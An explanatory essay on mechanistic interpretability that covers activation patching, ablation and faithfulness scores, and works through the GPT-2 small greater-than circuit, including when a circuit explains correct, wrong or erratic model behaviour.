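# When a circuit explains a model's behaviour: solvability, consistent behaviour and overgeneralisation

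## What a circuit is and what is claimed for it

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Nobody designs those parts by hand. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs are good, but it doesn't produce a description of how the network computes them. Whole networks are too large to analyse all at once, so researchers often choose one narrow behaviour, such as completing a particular kind of sentence, and look for the small part of the network responsible for it. They call that part a circuit and usually claim that it explains how the model does the task.

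### The transformer as a graph

Most work on circuits in language models concerns the transformer, the standard architecture for such models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. Earlier layers affect later ones through this stream, which does no processing of its own.

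Each layer has two kinds of component, attention heads and an MLP block. An attention head takes information from the stream at one token and adds it to the stream at another. The heads in a layer work independently, and their outputs add up. The MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron, or plain feed-forward network) works on each position separately, so it can use information from earlier tokens only if attention heads have already moved it there. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that circuit researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads.

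Because the stream is a sum, the input to any component is the sum of the outputs of everything before it, plus the original token vectors. The model can therefore naturally be drawn as a graph, where the nodes are heads and MLP blocks and each edge carries one node's output to another. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) writes the model as a graph G = (N, E) and a circuit as a subgraph C, with some of the nodes N and some of the edges E. Researchers choose how fine-grained the graph is. Some use whole layers as nodes, and others use single neurons.

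A subgraph is any selection of a model's nodes and edges. A circuit is a subgraph that is claimed to be responsible for a task or a behaviour. A task is a human-defined relation between inputs and correct answers, represented in practice by a dataset of prompts and answers. A behaviour is what the model does on those prompts, whether or not it answers correctly. The best-known task in this literature is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*. For example, the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

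Three studies have measured GPT-2 small's accuracy on IOI, using different prompts and scoring. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names and found that the model prefers the right one 99.3% of the time. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, had the model generate its answer and measured 92% accuracy on their own prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the model's errors on IOI, reports 79.7%. A circuit that accounts for the model's behaviour would have to account for its wrong completions too.

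### Patching and ablation

Researchers test whether a component matters by changing its activation (the vector it outputs on a given input) and observing the model's answer. The usual method starts with two prompts. The clean prompt is the one above, with the answer "Mary". The corrupted prompt is a near copy that differs in a way that affects the answer, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John".

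*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes activation patching as three runs. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and then on the corrupted prompt, storing the activations each time. In the third run, the researcher uses one of the two prompts but replaces a chosen component's activation with its stored value from the other. The rest of the computation proceeds as normal. If the answer shifts, the component carried something that differs between the two prompts.

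That last condition is easy to forget. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of two prompts, one asking which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asking the same about Joe Biden. Patching between them will find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden but will miss any component that makes the answer a country, since both prompts ask for one.

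Patching works in two directions. In noising, the researcher puts corrupted activations into a clean run to see what breaks the behaviour, which tests whether the component is necessary. In denoising, the researcher puts clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two methods can find different components. Suppose a component C produces the right output only if A and B both send it a clean signal. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run does nothing because B is still corrupted, so denoising one component at a time finds only C, while noising finds all three. If either A or B is enough for C, denoising finds all three. Noising one component at a time then misses A and B, because corrupting one leaves the other to supply the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda note that real transformers can contain both structures.

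Patching one component also changes everything downstream of it, so it can be hard to tell how an effect reached the output. If patching head A changes the output, A might act only through a later head B, or it might act directly while B picks up A's signal and boosts or cancels it. Ordinary patching cannot distinguish these cases, but path patching, which Wang and colleagues devised for their work on IOI, can. They run the model on the clean prompt with head A set to its corrupted value and all other heads frozen at their clean values, and record what the chosen receiver would compute. In a final run, they overwrite only the receiver with the recorded value. Any change in the answer must come from a signal that travelled from A to that receiver without passing through another head. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended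 the method to hypotheses about any set of paths from input to output.

Ablation is meant to delete a component's contribution, but something has to replace it. Zero ablation uses zeros. This can do damage unrelated to the task, because zero is not a special value for the model and later components may rely on an earlier one's average value as a kind of constant. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a reference set of prompts, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names, so the averaged output of a head that outputs a name still indicates that there is a name, but not which one. Resampling ablation, which is the same operation as noising, uses the component's activation on another prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists some less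 common options: optimal ablation, which uses the constant that least harms the model's predictions, and adding random noise to the input.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different ways of corrupting the input can lead to different conclusions about the same model. They suspect that some corruptions put the model into states it never reaches in normal use. Researchers also have no common practice to follow. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tabulated the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two matched in every respect.

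### Scoring a circuit

The standard test of a whole circuit is to ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The most common measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". The full GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on IOI, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The measure ignores components that raise both logits equally, and it suits the additive structure of the residual stream. Probabilities are less suitable because adding 2 to a logit can change a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. However, the logit difference can rise simply because a patch has lowered the wrong answer's logit.

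Faithfulness is the extent to which the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. With m for the metric, C for the circuit, G for the full model and "empty" for the model with every component ablated, the usual formula is

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means that it matches the full model. In a made-up example, the full model has a logit difference of 3.0, the circuit alone gets 2.4, and the fully ablated model gets 0 because it gives both names the same logit. Then f = 2.4/3.0 = 0.8. If the ablation values instead come from prompts in which the two names have swapped roles, the fully ablated model's logit difference will be as large as the full model's but in favour of the wrong name, so m(empty) = −3.0. If the circuit still gets 2.4, its score becomes 5.4/6.0 = 0.9. A circuit that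 gives both names the same logit would now score 0.5.

Some papers instead use the ratio m(C)/m(G), which in the example gives 0.8 for the first circuit under either ablation and 0 for the useless one. Wang and colleagues use this ratio to report that the IOI circuit keeps 87% of the full model's score, 3.10 out of 3.56, a shortfall of 0.46. Their fully ablated model should score close to zero, because the averaged activations no longer identify either name, so the two formulas should nearly agree. In other cases the formulas can differ, so a faithfulness figure is hard to interpret without knowing which formula and ablation produced it.

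The score can also fall outside the range 0 to 1. It is above 1 when a circuit outperforms the full model, which can happen if the circuit leaves out components that push against the right answer. Whether that is good depends on the aim. Mueller and colleagues argue that "faithfulness" has been used for two aims, finding the components that help performance and reproducing what the model does, including the effects of components that hurt performance. For the second aim, a score of 1.3 is as bad as 0.7, because both are equally far from the full model's score of 1.

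### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that they claim carry out a three-step algorithm: find all the names in the sentence, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and signal that this name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name mover heads away from "John". The name mover heads then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. Induction heads, and the previous token heads that feed them, provide a second way to detect the duplicate. The other heads fit the algorithm less well. Negative name mover heads make the right answer less likely, perhaps to guard against confident mistakes, and backup name mover heads take over the copying only when the researchers knock out the regular ones.

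### Location, interpretation and scope

The statement that this circuit explains how GPT-2 small does IOI contains at least three claims, and they can fail separately.

One claim is about location, that the parts in the circuit are the ones that matter for the behaviour. Patching, ablation and the faithfulness score all test this claim, and the IOI circuit's score of 87% is evidence for it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues state that locating a behaviour does not establish what the parts compute. The IOI result is limited even as a claim about location, because the researchers left every MLP block in place. When they removed all the MLP blocks after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

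The interpretive claim is that the parts carry out this particular algorithm. A high faithfulness score cannot establish that, since the same 26 heads would get the same 87% if they arrived at "Mary" by some other procedure. Establishing it takes experiments on what each head does. For the name mover heads, Wang and colleagues fed name tokens through the heads' own weights and checked whether the same name came out among the top five candidates. It did more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head, which is good evidence of copying. The evidence for the duplicate token heads is weaker, and the researchers say they skipped some of the checks for lack of time.

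An appealing algorithm can also be a poor guide to where in the model the computation happens. According to the well-known explanation of induction heads, in a text containing "A B", one head marks "B" as the token that followed "A", and when "A" appears again, a later head finds the mark and copies "B". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took a two-layer model and kept only the paths that this explanation requires. Those paths explained 28% of the induction heads' effect. Adding further paths, chosen after examining where the heads attend, raised the figure to 49%. The explanation may well be right in outline, but about half of the effect still ran through other connections.

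A claim about a circuit also has a scope, the range of inputs on which it holds. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 English first names. An activation patching result holds for the prompts used to obtain it and, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, implies nothing about the model's behaviour on others. The corrupted prompts also narrow the claim. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the corrupted version of an IOI sentence replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than producing the right name.

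Papers on circuits often present evidence for one of these claims but word the conclusion as if it covered all three, so it matters, for any circuit, which evidence supports which claim. All three claims also presuppose a behaviour to explain. Mueller and colleagues hold that the model should generally be able to do the task (solvability). A weaker condition would require only that its output depend on the input in some regular way, even if the answers are wrong (consistent behaviour). In Mueller and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 small got none of the addition problems right, though it does very well at IOI.

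## A case study: how GPT-2 handles "greater than"

GPT-2 small can't add, but it can do the simpler task of completing a date range. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", it mostly continues with two digits above 32, as an end date requires. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) looked for the circuit behind this behaviour. They also listed what a task needs before researchers look for its circuit, including solvability and, at minimum, consistent behaviour. They reported prompts on which GPT-2 small answers incorrectly because it uses the circuit.

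### The task and its two scores

All the sentences follow the template "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", where XX stands for the first two digits of the start year and YY for the last two. Hanna and colleagues drew the noun from a pool of 120 things that can have a duration, such as wars, sieges, marriages and epidemics, and varied XX from 11 to 17 and YY from 02 to 98. They call the task year-span prediction.

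Some of these limits come from the way GPT-2 splits text into tokens. It splits a rare year such as 1732 into "17" and "32", but keeps a common one such as 1700 as a single token. In ordinary text, the token "17" is therefore never followed by "00", so it would be unfair to expect the model to predict that continuation. The researchers left out every start year that is a single token, as well as the highest and lowest remaining year of each century, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer.

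They ran GPT-2 small on 10,000 of these sentences and averaged its predictions for each start year. The probability jumps just after the start year, as "greater than" would require, but falls again about 15 to 20 years later. The researchers suspect that the model has learned how long wars and pilgrimages usually last. Its behaviour is therefore narrower than the mathematical relation. For a start year of 1732, 1799 is as valid an end year as 1740, but the model gives it a lower probability.

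IOI has one right name and one wrong one, so a logit difference is enough to score it. Here dozens of answers can be right. Hanna and colleagues used two scores, with p(y) for the probability of the two-digit year y:

probability difference = (sum of p(y) for all y > YY) − (sum of p(y) for all y ≤ YY)

cutoff sharpness = p(YY + 1) − p(YY − 1)

Probability difference and cutoff sharpness can both range from −1 to 1. GPT-2 small's probability difference averages 81.7%. If the model put all its probability on two-digit years, that would mean about 91% on valid years and 9% on invalid ones. For a war that began in 1732, cutoff sharpness is the probability of "33" minus the probability of "31". The model's cutoff sharpness is 6.0%.

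The second score, cutoff sharpness, checks that the output depends on YY. A model that always answered "99" would get a perfect probability difference without using the start year, but its cutoff sharpness would be zero on almost every prompt. The researchers say that sharpness has no intrinsic connection to greater-than. The standard deviation of the sharpness, 7.2 points, is larger than its average, so the size of the step must vary a good deal from prompt to prompt.

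### From the logits back to the start year

Hanna and colleagues used path patching to find the circuit. They made the corrupted prompts by changing the last two digits of the start year to 01, as in "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". A component that normally raises the probability of years after 32 will then raise the probability of years after 01, many of which are wrong answers to the original prompt.

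The researchers worked backwards from the output. First they patched the direct connection from each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks to the logits, one at a time, at the last position in the sentence. The largest effects came from MLPs 8 to 11, the last four in the model (numbering starts at 0), and from head 9.1, which is head 1 in layer 9. The four MLPs can only get the start year through attention heads, so the researchers then patched the paths that lead into MLP 11, and after that the paths into MLPs 10, 9 and 8. MLP 11 depends mostly on the three MLPs before it. MLP 9 depends on head 9.1, and MLP 8 depends on six heads in layers 5 to 8.

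That makes seven heads and four MLP blocks. Hanna and colleagues' conference poster lists eight heads, adding head 6.1. This small difference is relevant to one of the transfer results below.

The heads attend to the start year. To see what they write into the residual stream, the researchers used the logit lens, which multiplies a component's output by the matrix that produces the model's logits to show which tokens the component makes more likely. The heads raise the logit of YY more than that of any other token in the vocabulary. Since YY is not a valid answer, this suggests that the heads only carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and that the MLPs turn it into a preference for later years.

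The logit lens supports this for three of the four blocks. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of the years after YY, whatever YY is, and MLP 11 does so for roughly the first fifty of those years. MLP 8 shows no such pattern, but patching shows that it contributes mainly through the later blocks. Corrupting its paths through those blocks lowers performance by 39%, compared with 14% for its direct path to the logits. MLP 10 contributes mainly through its direct path, where corruption lowers performance by 56%, compared with 16% for its indirect path.

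This account begins at layer 5, halfway through the model. In an appendix, the researchers trace the heads' input back to the tokens through MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0. They test the later part most thoroughly because the comparison happens there.

### Testing the circuit

For the main test, Hanna and colleagues gave the true start year only to the paths in the circuit and ran everything else on the 01 prompts. The probability difference was 72.7%. They report this as 89.5% of the full model's score, although 72.7 divided by 81.7 is 89.0%. This percentage is the plain ratio m(C)/m(G). A model that ran entirely on the 01 prompts would probably score below zero on the original years, which would make the normalised figure somewhat higher.

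The circuit's cutoff sharpness is 8%, a third higher than the full model's 6.0%, while its probability difference is a tenth lower than the full model's. The extended circuit has a probability difference of 71.5% and a sharpness of 10.5%. If the aim is to reproduce the model, the excess sharpness is an error. It suggests that some of what the researchers left out blurs the boundary between valid and invalid years.

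The opposite test ran the circuit on the 01 prompts and gave the true start year to the rest of the network. The probability difference fell to −36.6%. If all the probability went to two-digit years, only about 32% of it would be on valid ones. A score this far below zero makes sense if the circuit still works but has the wrong start year. It would then favour the years soon after 01, most of which lie before the true start. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the circuit is necessary, but strictly the test shows only that the rest of the network can't correct a misleading signal from it. Finding out what the rest of the network would do with no signal from the circuit would take a different experiment.

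The researchers also tested other circuits of similar size in similar parts of the model. Those that broke the route from the start year through the heads and MLPs to the logits scored very low. Circuits that kept at least one such route scored higher the more components they shared with the original circuit, and sharing MLPs helped most. This control is useful because a high score would mean much less if any eleven components from the upper half of the model could achieve it.

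### The same circuit on other prompts

The results so far concern sentences about how long something lasted. To test whether the circuit computes greater-than in general, Hanna and colleagues wrote new prompts that still call for a two-digit number. They looked at the model's predictions on each one and used path patching to see which components mattered. For some prompts, they also ablated every connection outside the original circuit and measured how much of the model's performance remained. The table below gives one example of each template.

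| How GPT-2 small treats the circuit | Prompt | Right answer | Model's answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses it rightly | "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | above YY | above YY | circuit alone recovers 98.8% |
| Uses it rightly | "The price of that necklace ranges from 17YY to 17" | above YY | above YY | circuit alone recovers 88.9% |
| Uses it rightly, with additions | "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | above YY | above YY | circuit alone recovers 67.8%; 90.3% after adding MLP 7 and two heads |
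| Doesn't use it, though it would serve | "17YY is smaller than 17" | above YY | always YY | other heads and MLPs matter instead |
| Uses it wrongly | "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | below YY | above YY | circuit alone recovers over 90% |
| Uses it wrongly | "The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | below YY | above YY | circuit alone recovers over 90% |

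The first two rows are good evidence that the circuit isn't specific to one sentence. The price prompt isn't about time, yet the circuit accounts for most of the model's behaviour on it (88.9% in the main text, "over 90%" in the appendix).

The rising sequence is less clear. GPT-2 small gets it right, but the original circuit recovers only about two thirds of the performance. Path patching found three more components, MLP 7 and heads 7.11 and 6.1, and adding them raised the figure to 90.3%. Head 6.1 appears in the poster's circuit but not in the paper's list, so how much this circuit differs from the original depends on which list is used. The researchers conclude that similar tasks use similar but not identical circuits. That seems right, but they don't say how much overlap two circuits need to count as the same.

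Given the prompt "17YY is smaller than 17", GPT-2 repeats YY every time, though the right answer is any number above YY. The model has a circuit that produces such numbers on a sentence about a war, but Hanna and colleagues report that it relies on a different set of heads and MLPs here. The researchers publish the model's predictions for this prompt but show patching results only for prompts where the model produced greater-than answers, which makes the finding about which components matter harder to check than the others in the table.

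In the last two rows, the model predicts years in the wrong direction. If a war ended in 1732, it must have started in that year or earlier, but GPT-2 small predicts a start year above 32. Years BC count down, so a war that began in 732 BC should end in a lower-numbered year, but the model again predicts a higher one. (The war could in principle have ended in the years AD, but that is implausible.) Path patching shows that the model uses much the same components as in the original task. Hanna and colleagues say that GPT-2 overgeneralises its use of the circuit.

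For these two prompts, the recovery figure of "over 90%" means that the circuit alone reproduces over 90% of a wrong behaviour. The patching results also change sign, because the right answers are now the lower years and corrupting a component of the circuit improves the model's score on the task. On the poster, Hanna and colleagues list both prompts among the behaviours that the circuit supports, alongside the prices and the rising sequence. This is consistent if "behaviour" means what the model does, right or wrong. Whether the wrong behaviour also counts against the circuit depends on what its discoverers claimed the circuit was for.

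Two more prompts required an operation other than greater-than. After the falling sequence "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16", the next number should be below YY, but the model's predictions were split about evenly above and below it. The sequence "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17" rises in steps of two, so the answer is 05. The model got this wrong, often predicting a step of one. The researchers say GPT-2 small relied on components outside the circuit in both cases.

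Hanna and colleagues chose these eight or so templates by hand, and they describe their transfer tests as primarily qualitative. They write that a proper answer would need an in-depth study of how similar circuits are, which they left outside the scope of the paper. The tests show that correct transfer, failure to use the circuit and misplaced use all occur in one small model, but not how common each is across the many ways of asking for a larger number in English.

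### What "general" claimed

In the abstract on the website of NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper in 2023, Hanna and colleagues say that GPT-2 small computes greater-than with "a complex but general mechanism that activates across diverse contexts". The abstract of the paper's current version omits "but general" and is otherwise the same.

Without "but general", the sentence makes a much weaker claim. A general mechanism for greater-than would be one that the model uses wherever the relation is called for, and presumably only there. GPT-2 fails to use the mechanism on "17YY is smaller than 17", where it should, and uses it on prompts about start years and BC dates, where it shouldn't. The claim that the mechanism activates across diverse contexts requires only that several kinds of prompt set it off, and even prompts on which it shouldn't run count as examples.

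The title still refers to "greater-than" without mentioning years. A reader who sees only the title and the 89.5% could easily take the score as evidence about the mathematical relation, but the researchers measured it on one sentence template. The transfer prompts cover some other sentences, each with its own score.

### A comparison or a lookup table

The tests so far show where in GPT-2 the computation happens and on which prompts, but not how MLPs 9 to 11 turn a start year into a preference for later years. Hanna and colleagues say they can't answer this conclusively.

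The way the model represents years gave one clue to how it compares them. The researchers took the vectors that enter the MLPs, one for each start year, and used principal component analysis to reduce them to the two dimensions in which they vary most. The years lined up in order around a curve. The outputs of the relevant heads showed the same order, but those of an irrelevant head didn't. Such an ordering would be useful for deciding which of two years is larger.

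But when the researchers removed those dimensions, performance hardly changed. They then used LEACE, which erases whatever a linear readout could recover about a chosen quantity, to remove the start year from the heads' output. The probability difference fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%. The order is real and appears where we would expect it, but the model's answers depend on it much less than the picture suggests. This is a good reason to be wary of explanations that rest only on a neat geometric pattern.

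The other lead was inside MLP 10, which has 3,072 neurons. Patching most of them one at a time had almost no effect. None of the few that matter can compute greater-than alone, because each neuron adds a fixed pattern of boosts and cuts across the possible answers, and the start year changes only the pattern's strength. The correct pattern has to shift with the start year, which the sum of many neurons can do. The ten most important neurons together give a rough version of greater-than, and the top hundred or two hundred give a result much like that of the whole MLP.

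A sum of this kind is compatible with a lookup table. The heads could deliver the start year, and the MLPs could then raise the probability of whichever years the model has memorised as coming after it. The table needn't be large, since there are fewer than a hundred start years. On this view, the model gets BC dates wrong because it uses the table in a context where it doesn't apply. Hanna and colleagues cite the weak causal evidence for the ordered representations, and the model's failure at related operations such as "less than", as evidence against a general mathematical ability. But they also point out that the model often identifies contexts that call for a larger number and finds the number to compare with, which suggests something better than rote recall. They conclude that the mechanism lies between memorisation and generalisation. The ablation scores can't distinguish memorisation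 from generalisation, since they only show where the computation happens.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability research company Goodfire, returns to the task with a different method. The team trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to imitate the MLP blocks of GPT-2 small. It reads the input to each block and predicts the output of that block and all later ones, using 589,824 features, of which only a few are active at a time. Single features are meant to be easier to interpret than single neurons. The team chose the most influential features on one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and then examined how those features behaved for about a hundred start years.

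The broad outline matched. Influence flowed from the start year to the end of the sentence, mostly through features in the later layers, and the strongest features favoured large numbers. The details were messier than in the original study:

- One of the top features raised years above 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it would support "62" even after 1790.
- Another was active only for start years from 06 to 14, and raised answers between about 10 and 30.
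- A third responded only to the start year 11 and raised answers near 11.
- One fairly influential feature, 14th out of 137, worked against the task by raising small numbers.
- Others had no obvious connection with greater-than. One raised even answers after odd start years, and in ordinary text it was most active just before the second half of a contrasting pair, as in "pros and cons".

Goodfire remark that the narrow features look more like special-case lookups than the neurons in the original study do. That would favour the memorisation account, but the evidence is weak. The team picked the features using a prompt whose start year was 11, so they were bound to find features specific to 11 if any existed. They acknowledge that pooling over several prompts might give a cleaner circuit, closer to the original. A transcoder that allows only a few active features might also split one smooth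 mechanism into many narrow pieces. The analysis looks at what each feature would add to the logits but, unlike the original study, doesn't ablate anything to see whether the answer changes. In several cases, a feature's contribution to the logits didn't match the texts on which it was most active, and the team could only guess at the reason.

The features also differ less from the original neurons than they seem to. Goodfire was puzzled that some leading features hardly responded to the start year, but Hanna and colleagues had already noted in their appendix on MLP 10 that many neurons contribute much the same thing whatever the start year. The fourth most important neuron, for instance, always favours later years. Both teams found parts that are crude individually, and the original study shows that such parts can together produce a sharp cutoff.

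### Conditions on the task, the dataset and the metric

In another appendix, Hanna and colleagues give advice on finding circuits for other abilities. This requires a task, a dataset and a metric, and they warn that not every choice will work.

The dataset should make it obvious what the model has to do. For example, "Paris is the capital of" is a good prompt for studying how a model recalls facts, but "Paris is in" is a poor one because it doesn't indicate which fact is wanted, and the model may assign its probability to words that are neither right nor wrong. The corrupted prompt, here "Rome is the capital of", should have the same length and belong to the same kind of task, so that both prompts activate the same circuit.

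The researchers insist most firmly that the choice of dataset defines what one is studying, so "it is essential that the scopes of the dataset and the intended task match". By this standard, their own dataset matches year-span prediction very well and greater-than rather badly. It contains no prices, bare sequences, explicit comparisons or sentences in which time runs backwards. When they tried a few of these, the circuit transferred in some cases but not others. If the original dataset had mixed them all together, an average faithfulness score could have hidden the differences.

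They set three requirements for the task itself. Each prompt should have a clearly delimited set of right and wrong answers. The model should be able to answer in a single pass, without generating a longer text. It should also be able to solve the task, because "if your model cannot solve the task, there may be no circuit". They then relax this last requirement, asking that the model at minimum show "consistent behavior (even if it's not exactly correct)".

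The paper says only that there *may* be no circuit, and it doesn't set a threshold for solving a task or define consistency. A model that gives the same answer to every prompt is consistent in the everyday sense. That isn't enough for path patching, which needs the model to respond differently to the clean and corrupted prompts. The paper's cutoff sharpness measure guards against such constant answers.

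Their advice on metrics fits the weaker condition too. They prefer a continuous score to plain accuracy, because patching a component often shifts the probabilities without changing the top answer. The score is usually the probability of the right answer minus that of the corrupted prompt's answer, for example "France" minus "Italy". If performance is hard to quantify, they suggest using KL divergence to measure how far patching moves the model's whole output distribution. KL divergence doesn't require right answers, but they note that it is harder to interpret and less specific to the task.

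The researchers' own prompts show that a model can behave consistently on a task it fails. Given "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small should predict an earlier year but consistently predicts later ones. The researchers could still identify the circuit responsible, but it is a circuit for predicting later years, since the model has no working method for predicting earlier ones there. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", the model fails the comparison completely and always copies YY. One could reasonably look for the circuit that does the copying, as long as nobody called it a circuit for "smaller than".

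## Behavioural evidence: is there a behaviour to explain?

Hanna and colleagues identified the circuit that makes GPT-2 small predict wrong start years for wars, so solvability isn't strictly necessary for finding a circuit. They did, however, need the model's answers to follow a regular pattern.

### A mechanism is a mechanism of something

Philosophers of biology describe a mechanism as a set of parts that together produce some phenomenon, as the parts of a heart produce its beat. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this account to neural networks. Researchers break a phenomenon down into sub-functions, a step for which Kästner and Crook cite the philosopher Carl Craver (2007), and assign each sub-function to a part of the system. Sometimes they also rebuild the mechanism from its parts as a check. Without a phenomenon, researchers have nothing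 to break down and no way to decide whether a part belongs to the mechanism.

In 1988 the philosophers James Bogen and James Woodward distinguished phenomena, such as the melting point of lead, from data, such as the thermometer readings from which scientists infer it. Each reading also reflects quirks of the instrument and the room, which a theory of melting doesn't have to explain. For a language model, the data are the completions of individual prompts, and the phenomenon is a regularity across them, such as completing each sentence with the name that occurs only once.

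The regularity can be an error. In one of Kästner and Crook's examples, the image model CLIP classified an apple as a phone when it had a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text. These neurons explained the mistake and made it easy to predict what the model would do with other labels, but they don't explain how CLIP recognises apples.

Researchers also have to describe the phenomenon correctly. Some neurons in an image classifier appeared to detect curves, but they might have detected only a limited set of curved objects. Researchers showed the network synthetic curves and found that the neurons responded regardless of fill and colour. If the neurons had responded only to certain objects, an explanation of "curve detection" would have explained something they didn't do.

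### The faithfulness score for four kinds of behaviour

The faithfulness formula shows why the behaviour has to be stable. The table below applies it to four imaginary models doing IOI. As before, m is the average logit difference, and the ablation values come from prompts where the two names have swapped roles.

| Model | m(G) | m(empty) | m(C) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right: picks the name that occurs once | 3 | −3 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
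| Consistently wrong: picks the repeated name | −3 | 3 | −2.4 | 0.9 |
| Erratic: hardly prefers either name | 0.05 | −0.05 | from −0.05 to 0.15 | from 0 to 2 |
| Mixed: right on 51% of prompts, wrong on 49% | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0.048 with both habits | 0.9 |
| The same mixed model | 0.06 | −0.06 | 1.224 with the right habit only | 10.7 |

The first two models get the same score because reversing the sign of all three values leaves the ratio unchanged. The circuit explains the second model's behaviour as well as it explains the first's, but the second model picks the repeated name, so its circuit is not a circuit for IOI, however high the score.

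For the consistently wrong model, a higher faithfulness score also no longer means better performance. A circuit with m(C) = −4 would score 1.17 because it is even more wrong than the full model, while a circuit that solved the task, with m(C) = 3, would score 0. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark summarises faithfulness over many circuit sizes, with a separate score for each of the two aims they distinguish. Only the score for reproducing the model, which rewards faithfulness close to 1, therefore makes sense for a model that is consistently wrong.

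The erratic model gives the right name about 51% of the probability that the two names share. The circuits in its row give it between 49% and 54%, so all are close to chance. But the formula divides by only 0.1 here, so a change of 0.2 in m(C) moves the score from 0 to 2. The same change would move the first model's score by only 0.03. A faithfulness of 0.9 for the erratic model could easily be luck.

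A neural network always produces the same logits for the same prompt, so its behaviour is never strictly random. But it can be erratic relative to a task, meaning that its answers vary with features of the prompt that the task's description leaves out. Researchers can still trace the computation on any single prompt, but they have no reason to expect the same explanation to hold for the next one.

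The mixed model is confident on every prompt, with a logit difference of 3 on 51% of them and −3 on the rest, but its average is almost the same as the erratic model's, so the two are easy to confuse. A circuit that reproduces both logit differences at 80% of their strength scores 0.9. One that does so only on the prompts the model gets right, and has a logit difference of 0 on the rest, scores 10.7. If the split were exactly even, the formula would divide by zero.

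Averaging can also spoil the search for the circuit. As Rai and colleagues describe, the usual discovery methods average each edge's effect over the whole dataset. An edge that pushes towards the right name on half of the prompts and away from it on the other half would have an average effect near zero, and the search could drop it. The remedy is to separate the two groups of prompts, since each has a stable behaviour and can have its own circuit and score. (A model that is always right may also use several mechanisms for one task, but its accuracy won't reveal that.)

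Even perfectly consistent behaviour isn't enough if the metric doesn't detect it. GPT-2 small always repeats YY after "17YY is smaller than 17". If it put all its probability on YY, Hanna and colleagues' probability difference would be −1, because YY isn't greater than itself. On the corrupted prompt the model would repeat 01, which isn't greater than YY either, so the score would also be −1. Faithfulness would then be undefined, because m(G) would equal m(empty). A metric that subtracted the probability of 01 from that of YY would go from 1 on the original prompt to −1 on the corrupted one, so researchers could use it to look for the copying circuit.

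### How researchers choose models and tasks

Mueller and colleagues considered four models and four tasks: IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and ARC, which consists of grade-school science questions split into an easy and a hard set. They ask that a model generally do well on both a task's prompts and the counterfactual prompts used for patching. Their main circuit results include GPT-2 small only for IOI, and Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model, for every task.

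Mueller and colleagues measured accuracy in two ways, by letting the model generate its answer freely and by comparing only the listed answers (ranked choice). The results can differ a lot. GPT-2 small gets 6% of the colour questions right by free generation and 30% by ranked choice. On IOI, Llama gets 71% by free generation and 100% by ranked choice, so it ranks the right name above the wrong one practically every time but generates something else in almost three cases out of ten. Mueller and colleagues note that ranked choice is closer to the metric behind their circuit scores, which also compares particular answers. A circuit that scores well on this metric may therefore explain why Llama ranks "Mary" above "John" without explaining what it writes.

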